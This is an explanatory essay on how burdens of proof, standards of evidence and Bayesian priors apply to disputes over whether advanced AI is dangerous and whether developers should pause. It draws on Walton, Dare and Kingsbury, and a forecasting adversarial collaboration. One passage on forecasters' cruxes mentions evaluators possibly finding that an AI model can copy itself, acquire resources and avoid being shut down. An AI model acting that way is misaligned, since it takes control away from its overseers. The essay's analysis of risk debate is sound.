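# Epistemic and practical burdens of proof in disputes over whether AI is dangerous

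## Two questions about AI danger, and what a burden of proof is

A burden of proof is a requirement on someone to support a stated claim to a stated standard, with a consequence if they fail. In a criminal trial, for example, the prosecution has to prove guilt, and the accused goes free if it cannot. People also often appeal to a burden of proof when they argue over whether advanced artificial intelligence could do grave harm to humanity. That argument mixes the question of whether advanced AI is dangerous with the question of what companies and governments should do now. The first is a question of evidence, while the second also depends on what would be lost by acting, by waiting and by being wrong.

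Suppose Ruth and Colin are discussing a company's plan to train an AI system far more capable than its current ones. Ruth thinks the company should hold off. Colin tells her to prove that AI is dangerous, and she tells him to prove that it is safe. Neither can, and each thinks the other has lost the argument.

Either demand could be about what to believe or about what to do:

| Demand | About belief | About action |
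|---|---|---|
| "Prove that AI is dangerous" | Give me enough evidence to believe that AI will do grave harm | Give me enough reason for the company to hold off |
| "Prove that it is safe" | Give me enough evidence to believe that AI will not do grave harm | Give me enough reason for the company to go ahead |

If Colin is asking about belief and Ruth about action, both may be right. The evidence could be too thin to conclude that AI will do grave harm and still be reason enough to wait. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) gives the example of an airplane engine that may have a serious defect. An airline can delay the flight without concluding that the engine is defective, because it judges that flying with a bad engine would be a worse mistake than delaying a good one. According to the entry, it would be "a strange coincidence" if accepting a statement into science and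 deciding on a protective measure always took the same evidence.

The engine is an easy case because little is lost by a delay. Ruth and Colin may disagree a great deal about how much would be lost by delaying AI, so the comparison doesn't settle the dispute in Ruth's favor. But it does show that Colin could be right about what to believe and the company's plan would still need discussion.

### Three things "AI is dangerous" can mean

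"Risk" has several established senses, and "dangerous" is about as loose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists, among others, an unwanted event that may happen (lung cancer), the cause of such an event (smoking), the probability of the event, and its expected value, which is the probability multiplied by a measure of severity. In the expected-value sense, a 1% chance of 1,000 deaths and a 10% chance of 100 deaths are equal risks, since each comes to ten expected deaths.

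Someone who says that AI is dangerous may be making any of these claims:

- **The prediction:** advanced AI will cause a stated grave harm.
- **The danger claim:** advanced AI has at least a stated probability, *r*, of causing that harm.
- **The recommendation:** someone should take a given measure, such as pausing the training of larger systems.

A person can accept the danger claim and reject the prediction. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, and its *FAQ* gives their median answer as at least a 5% chance of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. A researcher who answers 5% accepts the danger claim for *r* = 5% but is 95% confident that the harm will not happen. Whether AI researchers "think AI is dangerous" therefore depends on which claim is meant and, for the danger claim, on the harm, the probability and the period. One version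 of the survey question covered only the next hundred years. A 5% chance within a century implies at least a 5% chance over all time, but not the reverse. AI Impacts treats all these figures as rough estimates.

Evidence for the danger claim can even count against the prediction. Imagine that someone finds a revolver and thinks it is either fully loaded or empty, with about equal odds. Their credence (their degree of belief, as a probability between 0 and 1) that it would fire at the next pull of the trigger is about 1/2. They open the cylinder, find one round in six chambers, and spin it. Now their credence is 1/6. Before they looked, their credence that the gun had at least a one-in-ten chance of firing was also about 1/2, because the gun might have been empty. Now they are certain of that claim, but the prediction that the gun will fire has become less likely. No similar inspection is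 possible for AI, and the probability of catastrophe is much harder to pin down. Still, a finding that rules out very low estimates may also rule out very high ones. A good outcome doesn't refute the danger claim either, because a person who gave the harm a 5% chance may have judged the evidence correctly even if it never comes.

The recommendation needs different premises. In *Burden of Proof in Deliberation Dialogs*, the argumentation theorist Walton (2010) gives the simplest form of an argument for acting: I have a goal, this action is a means to it, so I ought to do it. Anyone can ask what other goals the action would obstruct, what alternatives there are, which option is most efficient, whether the action is possible, and what else it would bring about. Walton also gives a fuller version, taken from work by Katie Atkinson, Trevor Bench-Capon and Peter McBurney, which starts from the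 present circumstances and adds a value that the goal promotes.

The danger claim describes the circumstances but doesn't settle the rest of that argument. Suppose Ruth and Colin agree on a 5% chance of catastrophe, and Ruth concludes that the company should pause. Colin might answer that a less careful competitor would take over the work, that the new system would speed up medical research, or that outside testing would achieve as much at a lower price. He could give any of these replies and still accept the 5%. Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand, meanwhile, might support a measure because it costs almost nothing.

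The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* is a recommendation in this sense. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. They want the prohibition to remain until there is wide agreement among scientists that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. Evidence about danger bears directly on the scientific consensus. It might also change the public's mind, but it cannot replace the public's agreement.

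### The parts of a burden of proof

"The burden of proof is on you" leaves out what has to be proved and to what standard. Walton's *How the Context of Dialogue of an Argument Influences Its Evaluation* defines a burden of proof as a set {P, T, S}: the participants who bear it, the proposition they have to prove or cast into doubt, and the standard of proof they have to meet. *Burdens of Proposing* (Godden and Wells, 2022) uses the same three parts and adds that the duty to produce an argument normally applies only once somebody challenges the claim.

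The fourth part is the default, the belief or action that stands when nobody has met the burden. In a criminal trial, the prosecution bears the burden, the claim is that the accused is guilty, the standard is proof beyond reasonable doubt, and the default is acquittal. That default concerns what the court does. Dare and Kingsbury point out in *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place* (2008) that the law acts as if the accused were innocent and takes no position on whether they are. A juror who thinks the accused probably did it can therefore vote to acquit without contradiction.

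Defaults matter most when neither side can prove its case. Walton discusses an American dispute over imported drug ingredients, which followed deaths from contaminated heparin, a blood thinner. According to one member of a congressional committee, the Food and Drug Administration had to show at the border that a shipment was unsafe. He wanted the importer to have to show that it was safe. If nobody has been able to test a shipment, the existing rule lets it in and the proposed rule keeps it out, on the same evidence. Colin and Ruth are making the same pair of demands. If they are arguing about the company's plan, whichever demand is adopted decides what happens while the evidence stays inconclusive.

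A burden of proof can apply to belief or to action. An *epistemic burden* is the support someone needs before they may believe a claim or assert it as true. A *practical burden* is the support someone needs before they may adopt a course of action, including carrying on as before.

Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster (2012), in *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness*, distinguish a requirement to have evidence from a requirement to provide it in discussion. Someone who remarks that dinosaurs are extinct should have grounds for thinking so, but listeners would not normally ask for them. Listeners can be expected to ask for grounds immediately if someone denies that dinosaurs are extinct.

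The amount of support someone needs is the standard of proof. Walton gives four standards from Carneades, a formal model of argument that he developed with Thomas Gordon. Write *W*⁺ for the weight of the arguments for a claim and *W*⁻ for the weight of those against it:

- **Scintilla of evidence:** at least one argument supports the claim.
- **Preponderance of the evidence:** the claim meets the scintilla standard, and *W*⁺ > *W*⁻.
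- **Clear and convincing evidence:** the claim meets the preponderance standard, and *W*⁺ exceeds *W*⁻ by more than a specified threshold, α.
- **Beyond reasonable doubt:** the claim meets the clear and convincing standard, and *W*⁻ is below a specified threshold, β.

Suppose that α is 0.4 and β is 0.2, and that the arguments for a claim weigh 0.8 and those against it 0.3. The margin is 0.5, so the evidence is clear and convincing. It is not proof beyond reasonable doubt, because the opposing arguments weigh more than 0.2. More supporting arguments cannot change that unless they also weaken the objections. So neither "AI will do grave harm" nor "AI will do no grave harm" can meet the highest standard while serious objections to it remain.

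The standard of proof is easy to confuse with the probability stated in a danger claim. Ruth might undertake to show, by a preponderance of the evidence, that AI has at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The 5% is part of her claim, and preponderance of the evidence is the standard she has to meet in supporting it. She doesn't have to show that a catastrophe is more likely than not, and if Colin demanded that, he would be asking her to prove a different claim.

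### Kinds of discussion, and shifts between them

Whether an argument is good depends partly on the purpose of the discussion. In 1995 Walton and the logician Erik Krabbe sorted discussions into types by their starting situation and their goal. The types are idealised, and real conversations fit them only roughly.

A *persuasion dialogue* starts from a conflict of opinions. Each side tries to win the other over, and the goal of the dialogue is to resolve the disagreement or at least clarify it. In an example Walton adapts, Paul argues that his car is safe because it has an airbag. Olga replies that newspapers have reported airbags expanding without cause. Paul calls newspapers an unreliable source on technology and cites a consumer magazine.

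*Inquiry* starts from a need for proof. The participants cooperate to prove or disprove a claim or, failing that, to establish that the evidence is insufficient. In the strictest form, the standard of proof is very high and the results are cumulative, meaning that an accepted statement stays accepted until the inquiry closes. Walton puts this form at one end of a spectrum. Where there is more uncertainty, participants still cooperate but must be able to retract statements. Research on AI risk belongs nearer the uncertain end, because a finding about one generation of systems may not hold for the next.

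*Deliberation* starts from a practical choice and aims to find the best available course of action. The participants have a governing question, such as what the company should do with its plan, but may have no proposal at the start. Theorists disagree about whether anyone in a deliberation bears a burden of proof. Walton and Krabbe's other types are negotiation, which seeks a settlement between competing interests; information-seeking; and eristic dialogue, or quarrelling. Walton's later lists add a seventh type, discovery, which looks for a hypothesis worth testing. It comes from 2001 work by McBurney and Simon Parsons.

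An argument that is good in one type of dialogue can be worthless in another. Godden and Wells give the example of the argument from bad practical consequences, which can be legitimate in deliberation but is out of place in inquiry. If Colin says that stopping work on advanced AI would delay new medicines, he has given a reason against stopping but no evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

The topic alone does not determine the type of dialogue. Walton notes that the debaters who argue over whether colleges should ban fraternities cannot impose a ban themselves. Although they are discussing an action, they may only be trying to persuade each other. Most people who argue about pausing AI are in the same position. Ruth and Colin do not run the company, so they may well be having a persuasion dialogue about what it should do.

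Discussions can also change type midway, which Walton and Krabbe call a dialectical shift. Walton gives the example of a legislature debating whether to install a new dam. The members shift from deliberating to seeking information when they consult engineers and ecologists about how to build the dam, what it would cost and how it would affect the local ecology. They then return to the original question better able to answer it. Walton and Krabbe call a helpful shift like this an embedding.

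Other shifts hinder discussion. Walton (1993), in *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies*, describes an exchange in the Canadian House of Commons in 1989, when the government was planning a new goods and services tax. The leader of the opposition asked the finance minister why he did not apply the tax to all his party's lies in the last election campaign. The minister replied that he had heard no question, only "needless abuse". The opposition leader's remark invited a quarrel and gave the House no information about the tax.

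A shift can do damage even when everyone stays civil. Suppose the members debating the dam had told the ecologists to prove beyond reasonable doubt that it would wipe out the river's fish, and had agreed to treat anything less as a decision to build. They would have discussed the fish seriously but never compared the dam with its alternatives. Colin's demand for proof could help or harm his conversation with Ruth. It helps if they look at the evidence, form a rough view of how likely the harm is, and then return to the company's plan. But if he treats her failure to prove the prediction as approval of the plan, the company goes ahead although nobody has argued that it should.

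## Who has to prove what when the question is whether AI is dangerous

Suppose Ruth and Colin put the company's plan aside and try only to find out whether advanced AI is dangerous. Ruth defends the danger claim with *r* = 5%, meaning she thinks AI has at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100. Colin thinks the chance is lower. They argue all afternoon, and neither persuades the other. Has one of them lost?

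Dare and Kingsbury reject the rule, which many people would accept, that whoever makes a claim has to prove it. That rule would put the burden of proof on Ruth. When people are trying to find out what is true, they write, "the burden of proof is on all of us alike", apart from some special cases. Ruth needs good evidence that the chance is at least 5%, and Colin needs equally good evidence that it is below 5%. If neither has it, both should suspend judgment.

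The rule that whoever makes a claim must prove it is also hard to apply. "AI is dangerous" and "AI is safe" both sound like positive claims, and each is roughly the denial of the other. Adding a number doesn't help, because Colin's view that the chance is between zero and 5% is as much a claim about AI as Ruth's. If he says the chance is below one in a thousand, he is making an even stronger claim.

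### Why trials and debates have defaults

An uneven burden of proof requires better evidence from one side than from the other, and if that side's evidence falls short, the other side's view stands. Dare and Kingsbury argue that an uneven burden is legitimate only if it helps the discussion achieve its aim. They then show that the best-known examples come from discussions whose main aim is something other than truth.

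In formal debates, even a weak argument stands until the opposing team rebuts it. Under one debating association's guidelines, adjudicators cannot penalize a factual error unless the other team points it out. These rules are meant for comparing debaters and would be poorly suited to learning about the topic.

Courts try to establish who committed a crime, but they sometimes give more weight to protecting people's rights. Dare and Kingsbury describe the New Zealand case of Chris Fowlie. Police found marijuana in his pocket, but the judge ruled the search unreasonable and dismissed the charge. A court that wanted only the truth could have admitted the evidence and recommended separate proceedings against the police.

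Safety decisions work in a similar way. Tim hires a handyman to clean his upstairs gutters. The handyman's ladder is too short, so Tim offers his own. If the handyman asks whether it is safe, Tim has to show that it is. According to Dare and Kingsbury, Tim has this burden because a fall would be much worse than a dirty gutter, not because he vouched for the ladder.

If Tim has no evidence either way, the handyman should stay on the ground, but he need not conclude that anything is broken, just as the airline need not conclude that its suspect engine is faulty. Aijaz and colleagues, who discuss a version of the same story, explain that the burden is uneven because one possible mistake is worse than the other. When the two mistakes are equally bad, as when someone late for an appointment has to guess whether to turn left or right, the burden is even.

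People who say that AI companies should prove their systems safe often have something like the ladder in mind. That may be a good argument about what the companies should be allowed to do, but it doesn't help Ruth with the danger claim, because a lack of proof that AI is safe is compatible with any probability of catastrophe from very low to very high.

### When a default gets in the way of the truth

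Dare and Kingsbury argue that when the aim is truth, treating one view as the default usually makes matters worse, because people then hold it to a lower standard than its rivals. Their main example is peptic ulcers, which doctors in the early 1980s generally believed were caused by excess acid. In 1983 two Australian researchers, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, began reporting evidence that linked ulcers to a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*. In one of Marshall's studies, every participant with a duodenal ulcer had the bacterium, and nobody without gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining, had it. When Marshall submitted this result to the Australian Gastroenterology Society's annual meeting, it was one of only eight submissions rejected out of 67.

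In 1988 Marshall and Warren compared antibiotics with the standard treatment in a double-blind trial and clearly showed the bacterium's role in ulcers. The US National Institutes of Health did not recommend antibiotics as the default treatment until 1994. Dare and Kingsbury think the medical profession put too heavy a burden of proof on the bacterial theory by treating "no acid, no ulcer" as the view to keep until the evidence against it became overwhelming.

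Scientists might reply that supporters of a new theory should have to do more work than supporters of an established one. Dare and Kingsbury agree that they usually do, but deny that they have to meet a higher standard. Supporters of an established theory can cite evidence that other people have already gathered and tested, while supporters of a new one have to produce their own. Likewise, if decades of testing had shown that highly capable AI systems reliably do what people intend, Colin could cite the results and Ruth would have a lot of work to do. He couldn't get the same advantage just by pointing out that most people had never worried about AI.

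In the ulcer case, Dare and Kingsbury also quote a critic who says that acid-blocking drugs were already healing about 95% of ulcers within several weeks and had few side effects, while the first antibiotic in wide use against the bacterium had more. Doctors therefore had some reason to demand strong evidence before they changed their prescriptions, but that did not make the bacterial theory any less likely to be true or justify keeping Marshall off the program.

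Dare and Kingsbury allow exceptions when an uneven burden helps people find the truth. A used-car buyer normally has to check the car for faults, because the seller has a motive to hide them and the buyer has a motive to look. Taxpayers have to prove their income, because they keep the records. An AI company may have a motive to hide bad test results, like the seller, and it holds those results, like the taxpayer. That could justify having outsiders inspect its systems or having the company disclose what it knows. Either measure would aim to bring out evidence, which might favor Colin.

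### Having evidence and presenting it

Dare and Kingsbury's view seems to conflict with how sensible people talk, since they expect an explanation from someone who denies that dinosaurs are extinct but not from someone who agrees. Aijaz and colleagues resolve the conflict by distinguishing the requirement to have evidence from the requirement to provide it. They call the first an *attitudinal burden*, because it applies to whatever attitude a person takes toward a claim, and the second a *dialectical burden*. An attitudinal burden is an epistemic burden when the attitude is belief.

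A dialectical burden can pass back and forth between the people in a dispute. If Ruth gives a good argument that AI is dangerous, it becomes Colin's turn to respond. An attitudinal burden doesn't shift this way. Colin is still required to have grounds for his belief after he has presented them.

On attitudinal burdens, Aijaz and colleagues agree with Dare and Kingsbury that both sides need equally good evidence when truth is the only aim. Their reason is that credence in a claim and credence in its denial always add up to 100%. Evidence that raises Ruth's credence in the danger claim from 40% to 60% must therefore lower her credence in its denial from 60% to 40%.

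A person could consistently refuse to believe that AI is dangerous until their credence reached 95%, yet be ready to believe that it isn't at 60%. But if they cared only about the truth, they would have no reason to treat the two claims differently. The usual reason for doing so is that one mistake would do more harm than the other, and avoiding harm is a separate aim from believing what is true.

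Applying the same standard of proof to both sides can leave neither claim justified. If believing either claim requires 90% credence, someone with 60% credence in one of them should believe neither. Aijaz and colleagues add that a settled neutral position also needs support. If Colin says that nobody can form a reasonable view about AI catastrophe, he needs grounds for that claim too.

Dialectical burdens are different, because people have limited time and cannot examine every claim from the beginning. Aijaz and colleagues describe three kinds of discussion in which an uneven dialectical burden can help even when everyone wants only the truth:

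- Somebody says something highly plausible, such as that their name is Chris. Anyone who doubts it should normally explain why.
- Somebody says something outrageous or revolutionary, such as that the Crimean War never happened. They should normally give a reason before others spend time on it.
- One participant has evidence that the others lack. It is usually quicker for that person to share it than for everyone else to go looking.

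Whether a claim seems plausible or outrageous depends partly on who is listening. Colin would probably have to explain himself first at a meeting of AI safety researchers, while Ruth would probably have to go first among people who think of AI catastrophe as science fiction. The evidence about AI could be the same in both rooms, and so could the standard each of them has to meet before believing anything.

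Getting a hearing for a claim also takes less than proving it. Aijaz and colleagues suggest that someone with an outrageous claim might even out the dialectical burden by saying that an expert told them. Ruth could point to the median answer in the AI Impacts survey. That is enough to make the danger claim worth answering, though it doesn't establish that the researchers are right. Colin then has to say what is wrong with their reasoning or why their opinion is poor evidence, rather than just call the claim outlandish.

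This also gives a fairer account of the ulcer dispute. Gastroenterologists could reasonably have asked Marshall to make his case first, but they were wrong to keep asking him for more after he had produced a striking result. It was then their turn to explain the result or test it. An uneven dialectical burden saves time only if it can shift to the other side. If Colin spends years questioning Ruth's arguments and never presents his own, people will have hardly examined the case against danger, even though they have studied the case for it closely.

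The burden of proof also depends on who has to be convinced. The pianist Edward Steuermann met a man who said he had written an essay proving that nobody could play twelve-tone music from memory. Steuermann answered that he did so himself, and the man told him he was lying. Aijaz and colleagues observe that if the aim were to inform the onlookers, Steuermann could rely on his authority and ignore the accusation. If he and the man were trying to reach agreement, he would have to offer some evidence, perhaps by playing the music from memory. People who warn about AI often appeal to what leading researchers think. That may be reasonable for an audience that trusts those researchers, but it won't do much to persuade a skeptic who thinks the researchers are wrong.

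### A low prior is not a burden of proof

Colin might accept all this and still say that Ruth has the harder case, because a catastrophe caused by AI seemed very unlikely to him from the start. He would be describing his *prior*, which is his credence before he takes some piece of evidence into account. Bayes' rule gives the credence he should have afterwards. In terms of odds, it is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

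The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose Colin initially thinks there is a 0.1% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, and Ruth thinks there is a 10% chance. They then learn something that is 50 times as likely if AI will cause such a catastrophe as if it won't.

| | Credence before | Odds before | Odds after | Credence after |
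|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colin | 0.1% | 1 to 999 | 50 to 999 | about 4.8% |
| Ruth | 10% | 1 to 9 | 50 to 9 | about 85% |

Ruth and Colin have both responded correctly to the same evidence. Neither has proved anything, and Colin still thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely. But his credence in the prediction has risen a lot and is now almost at the 5% that Ruth's danger claim requires, so they nearly agree about that claim. If he said only that the prediction remained unproven, he would be right, but he would leave out the most important thing he had learned, which is that the prediction is much more likely to be true than he had thought.

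The difference between a low prior and a default grows as evidence accumulates. Suppose two more results arrive, each just as strong and independent of the others. Colin's credence rises to about 71% and then to about 99%. If he instead treats "AI will not cause a catastrophe" as a default, he returns to 0.1% whenever a result falls short of proof. Each result alone raises his credence only to 4.8%, so he dismisses each in turn and ends back at 0.1%. Real evidence about AI is seldom this strong or this independent, but weaker evidence would add up in the same way, more slowly.

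A prior needs support too. Colin cannot justify a prior of 0.1% for catastrophe just by saying that he is cautious about new claims, because that prior also assigns 99.9% to no catastrophe.

The saying that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence makes sense as a point about priors. To reach even odds, Ruth, who starts from a prior of 10%, needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9, while Colin, who starts from 0.1%, needs a ratio of 999. The investor Marc Andreessen has similarly demanded extraordinary proof from people who warn about AI. But the saying doesn't help decide which claims are extraordinary, and people who disagree about AI tend to disagree about that too.

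### An experiment with skeptics and worriers

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an attempt to find out why informed people disagree so much. It was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people with opposing views work together to find out what would change their minds. The researchers ran it in April and May 2023 for the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better forecasts, and *Risk Analysis* published a version of the paper in 2025.

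The researchers recruited 11 skeptics and 11 people who were concerned about AI. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting events such as elections and wars, and the other two were experts in relevant fields. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI. All of them estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either human extinction or a collapse of humanity's population or economy to a tiny fraction of its present size for at least a million years.

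For eight weeks the participants read, argued on an online forum and made forecasts. Every two weeks each of them had a video call with someone from the other group. On these calls they summarized each other's views and looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their estimates. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, most of which would have an answer by 2030.

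| Median estimate of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |

The discussions did little to produce even the small convergence. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap either, since each group could summarize the other's arguments well.

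The result shows how hard this disagreement can be to resolve, but it is weak evidence of what experts in general think, since the sample was small and the researchers had picked people because they disagreed. In other fields, too, scholars who take part in adversarial collaborations often keep their original theories. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of the scholars surveyed described some change of belief, 24% described none, and 41% said it was complicated.

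One of the strongest cruxes was whether evaluators would find by 2030 that an AI model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Riley, the alias of a concerned participant, put the chance of catastrophe at 30% and would raise it to 35% if they did. Flint, a skeptic, would go from 1.1% to 1.3%. Riley's increase is 25 times as large in percentage points, but in the terms of Bayes' rule, the finding would multiply Riley's odds by about 1.3 and Flint's by about 1.2. They gave the evidence almost the same weight but started from very different estimates. They also disagreed about how likely the finding was, with Riley putting it at 55% and Flint at 1%.

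On other questions the groups did disagree about what counted as evidence. If researchers who work on aligning AI with human intentions became much less worried by 2030, the concerned group would become much less worried too, but the median skeptic would not change their estimate at all. Like the man who accused Steuermann of lying, the skeptics did not accept the authority the other side relied on.

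### Which claim is the extraordinary one?

Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The skeptics thought it was the claim that AI would wipe out a species that had survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned group thought it was the claim that humanity would survive alongside something much more intelligent than itself, and pointed out that when humans arrived on most continents, many of the large mammals there went extinct.

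A concerned participant with the alias Teshi noticed that the groups also estimated the risk in opposite ways. Skeptics tended to list the things that would all have to go wrong for humanity to die out and then multiply the probabilities, which Teshi called default-success reasoning. In default-failure reasoning, people list the things that would all have to go right for humanity to survive.

This can matter a lot, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a catastrophe requires four things to go wrong, each with a 20% chance given the ones before it. The chance of catastrophe is then 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. Now suppose instead that survival requires three things to go right, each with a 90% chance given the ones before it. The chance of survival is then 0.9³, or about 73%, which leaves about a 27% chance of catastrophe. None of the individual probabilities looks extreme, but the two results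 are about as far apart as the two groups' estimates were.

Both calculations describe the same future, so the probabilities of survival and catastrophe they produce should add up to 100%. If they don't, the person doing them has left out some routes to one of the outcomes or misjudged some of the steps. Someone who does only one of the calculations may never notice these mistakes. The word "default" is misleading because neither outcome should be assigned the remaining probability until somebody has checked that the list of routes to the other is complete.

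When the Forecasting Research Institute posted a summary of the project online, one reader argued that the concerned group had the burden of proof. Nobody had ever built an AI with general human abilities or a technology capable of killing everyone, the reader wrote, so people who expected a break with history had to explain why it was coming. Another reader replied that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that the concerned group deserved no credit for taking on the harder case.

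Both readers had a point, but neither needs a burden of proof to make it. The historical record is evidence that supports a low prior, and the poor record of complicated arguments is a reason to give each new one a modest likelihood ratio. Ruth has to take both into account. Colin has to recognize that the historical record covers a world without highly capable AI, so it becomes a weaker guide as such systems arrive.

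### How the forecasts of AI progress have fared

Most of the cruxes from 2023 won't have answers until 2030. But the skeptics all took part in a larger forecasting tournament in 2022, and some of its questions have been settled. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of them. Both superforecasters and experts underestimated AI progress. On three benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that occurred, and experts 24.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

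Other comparisons had similar results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment from 2021 to 2023 in which experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, superforecasters by more. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the rapid progress of the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters were again among the most mistaken, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected too little progress, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

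The 2022 tournament doesn't support the conclusion that the concerned group was also right about the danger. Across all the settled questions, including those on climate technology and weapons, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk. Forecasting a benchmark score a few years ahead may also be a very different skill from judging whether humanity will survive the century.

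Estimates of the risk have not converged either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) attributes to Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, an estimate of a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. It contrasts this with an expert panel's estimate of a 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050. The figures are not strictly comparable because they cover different outcomes and periods, but the gap is still wide.

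Faster progress is evidence against one part of the skeptics' case, their slow timetable. Both groups in the 2023 project gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in most economically important mental work by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic by 2450. Skeptics expected breakthroughs, robotics and adoption to take a long time. They also doubted that a capable AI would develop goals that led it to kill everyone, and recent progress is much weaker evidence on that question. A skeptic whose 0.1% rested mainly on the timetable should have raised it considerably by now, while one who relied mainly on the argument about goals has less reason to change it.

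## Who has to prove what when the question is what to do

Ruth and Colin may never agree on how likely an AI catastrophe is, but the company still has to decide whether to train its new system. Governments face a similar but broader choice about what to do with the next generation of AI models. Three common proposals are to let developers continue unchanged, to require safety tests before they release a model, and to have them pause.

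People who agree that AI is dangerous can still disagree about what to do. *Pause For Thought*, an article on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a 2023 debate about pausing AI in which everyone thought that AI was dangerous and might even destroy the world. They disagreed about what a pause meant, whether it was possible, and whether it would make things better or worse.

### The eight stages of a deliberation

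Hitchcock, McBurney and Parsons (2001), in *A Framework for Deliberation Dialogues*, describe how a group would ideally decide what to do. They wanted a model that software agents could follow, and they developed it further in *The eightfold way of deliberation dialogue* (2007). It has eight stages:

| Stage | What the participants do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Raise the governing question | "What should be done about the next generation of AI models?" |
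| Inform | Discuss goals, limits, relevant facts and ways of judging proposals | They share test results and agree that they want new medicines as well as safety |
| Propose | Suggest possible actions | Continue, test or pause |
| Consider | Comment on the proposals | Someone says that a pause in one country would help developers elsewhere |
| Revise | Change the proposals, the goals or even the question, and check facts | They change the pause so that it starts only when other countries join |
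| Recommend | Put one option forward for everyone to accept or reject | Ruth recommends testing |
| Confirm | Confirm that they accept it | Everyone agrees to testing |
| Close | End the discussion | |

The participants can return to most stages as often as they like, but they cannot recommend anything before somebody has made a proposal.

The Revise stage draws on work by the philosopher Harald Wohlrapp, who thought people should often respond to an objection by improving the proposal. If someone objects that greedy relatives could abuse a law permitting euthanasia, the law's supporters can add a rule that the patient must be of sound mind and consent in advance.

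New options can also turn up late in a deliberation. In *Dialectical Models of Deliberation, Problem Solving and Decision Making*, Walton, Toniolo and Norman imagine two people choosing between chocolate and vanilla ice cream when the shop owner brings out a tub of cherry. They warn against reducing a choice with several options to a yes-or-no question. People who argue only about whether to pause AI make this mistake by leaving out testing and other measures short of a pause.

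Hitchcock and colleagues assume for simplicity that everyone has to accept a recommendation before the group adopts it. They also allow a discussion to close without a decision. Friends who cannot agree on a restaurant go without dinner, but developers can go on training new models while people disagree about AI, so failing to decide may have the same effect as deciding to continue.

### When somebody has to prove something

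Walton thinks that nobody has a burden of proof early in a deliberation, when people are still brainstorming and can point out weaknesses in their own ideas and strengths in other people's. A burden arises once someone defends a proposal as the best answer. He argues that the deliberation then turns into a persuasion dialogue, and turns back into a deliberation when the group makes its decision.

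*Distinctive features of persuasion and deliberation dialogues* (Atkinson, Bench-Capon and Walton, 2013) shows that the type of dialogue can change the decision. It gives two versions of a conversation in which Harry, Jane and George choose a restaurant. In the persuasion version, Harry wants to go to the Thai Palace, and the others agree after he answers George's worry about the cost of getting there and Jane's about whether the food is healthy. In the deliberation version, the three list restaurants without defending any of them, work out what matters most to the group, and choose an Italian restaurant because it is closer.

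The restaurants and the three people's tastes are the same in both versions. But when Harry was trying to persuade the others, he only had to answer their objections, and he could succeed without showing that his choice was best for the group. Ruth or Colin could likewise win an argument about one AI policy before anyone had properly looked at the other policies.

To guard against this, Walton would normally have the group accept a proposal only if it has better arguments than every alternative. He compares this standard to the preponderance of the evidence. Ruth therefore has to show that the case for a pause is stronger than the case for testing and the case for continuing. She doesn't have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a pause is wise, or that AI will cause a catastrophe without one. Colin has to meet the same standard for whatever he supports.

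Ruth and Colin can suspend judgment about whether AI will cause a catastrophe, but they cannot do the same with the company's plan, because the company will either train the new system or not.

### The precautionary principle

Many people think dangerous proposals should face a higher standard from the start. A well-known form of this idea is the *precautionary principle*, which came into use in Europe in the 1970s to let regulators stop pollution before they had conclusive evidence of harm. Walton defines it roughly as the rule that a proposal's supporters bear the burden of proof when the proposal could do grave or permanent damage to people or the environment and science has not conclusively ruled this out.

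Officials applied the principle early on to ships that emptied their bilges into the ocean. Nobody had enough data to assess the effects, but officials could ban the practice without waiting for evidence of harm.

The Rio Declaration of 1992 contains a weaker version of the precautionary principle. Where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. The declaration doesn't require anyone to prove that an activity is safe.

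Walton's definition doesn't specify how serious or likely the harm must be, or how strong the evidence of safety must be. If regulators demanded certainty, they could block every new food, because nobody can prove that a food will never hurt anyone. Caution can also do harm. Critics of the principle blame fear of chlorinated water for an outbreak of cholera. They also cite officials who were reluctant to allow folic acid in food because it might hide a vitamin B12 deficiency, even though it reduces birth defects.

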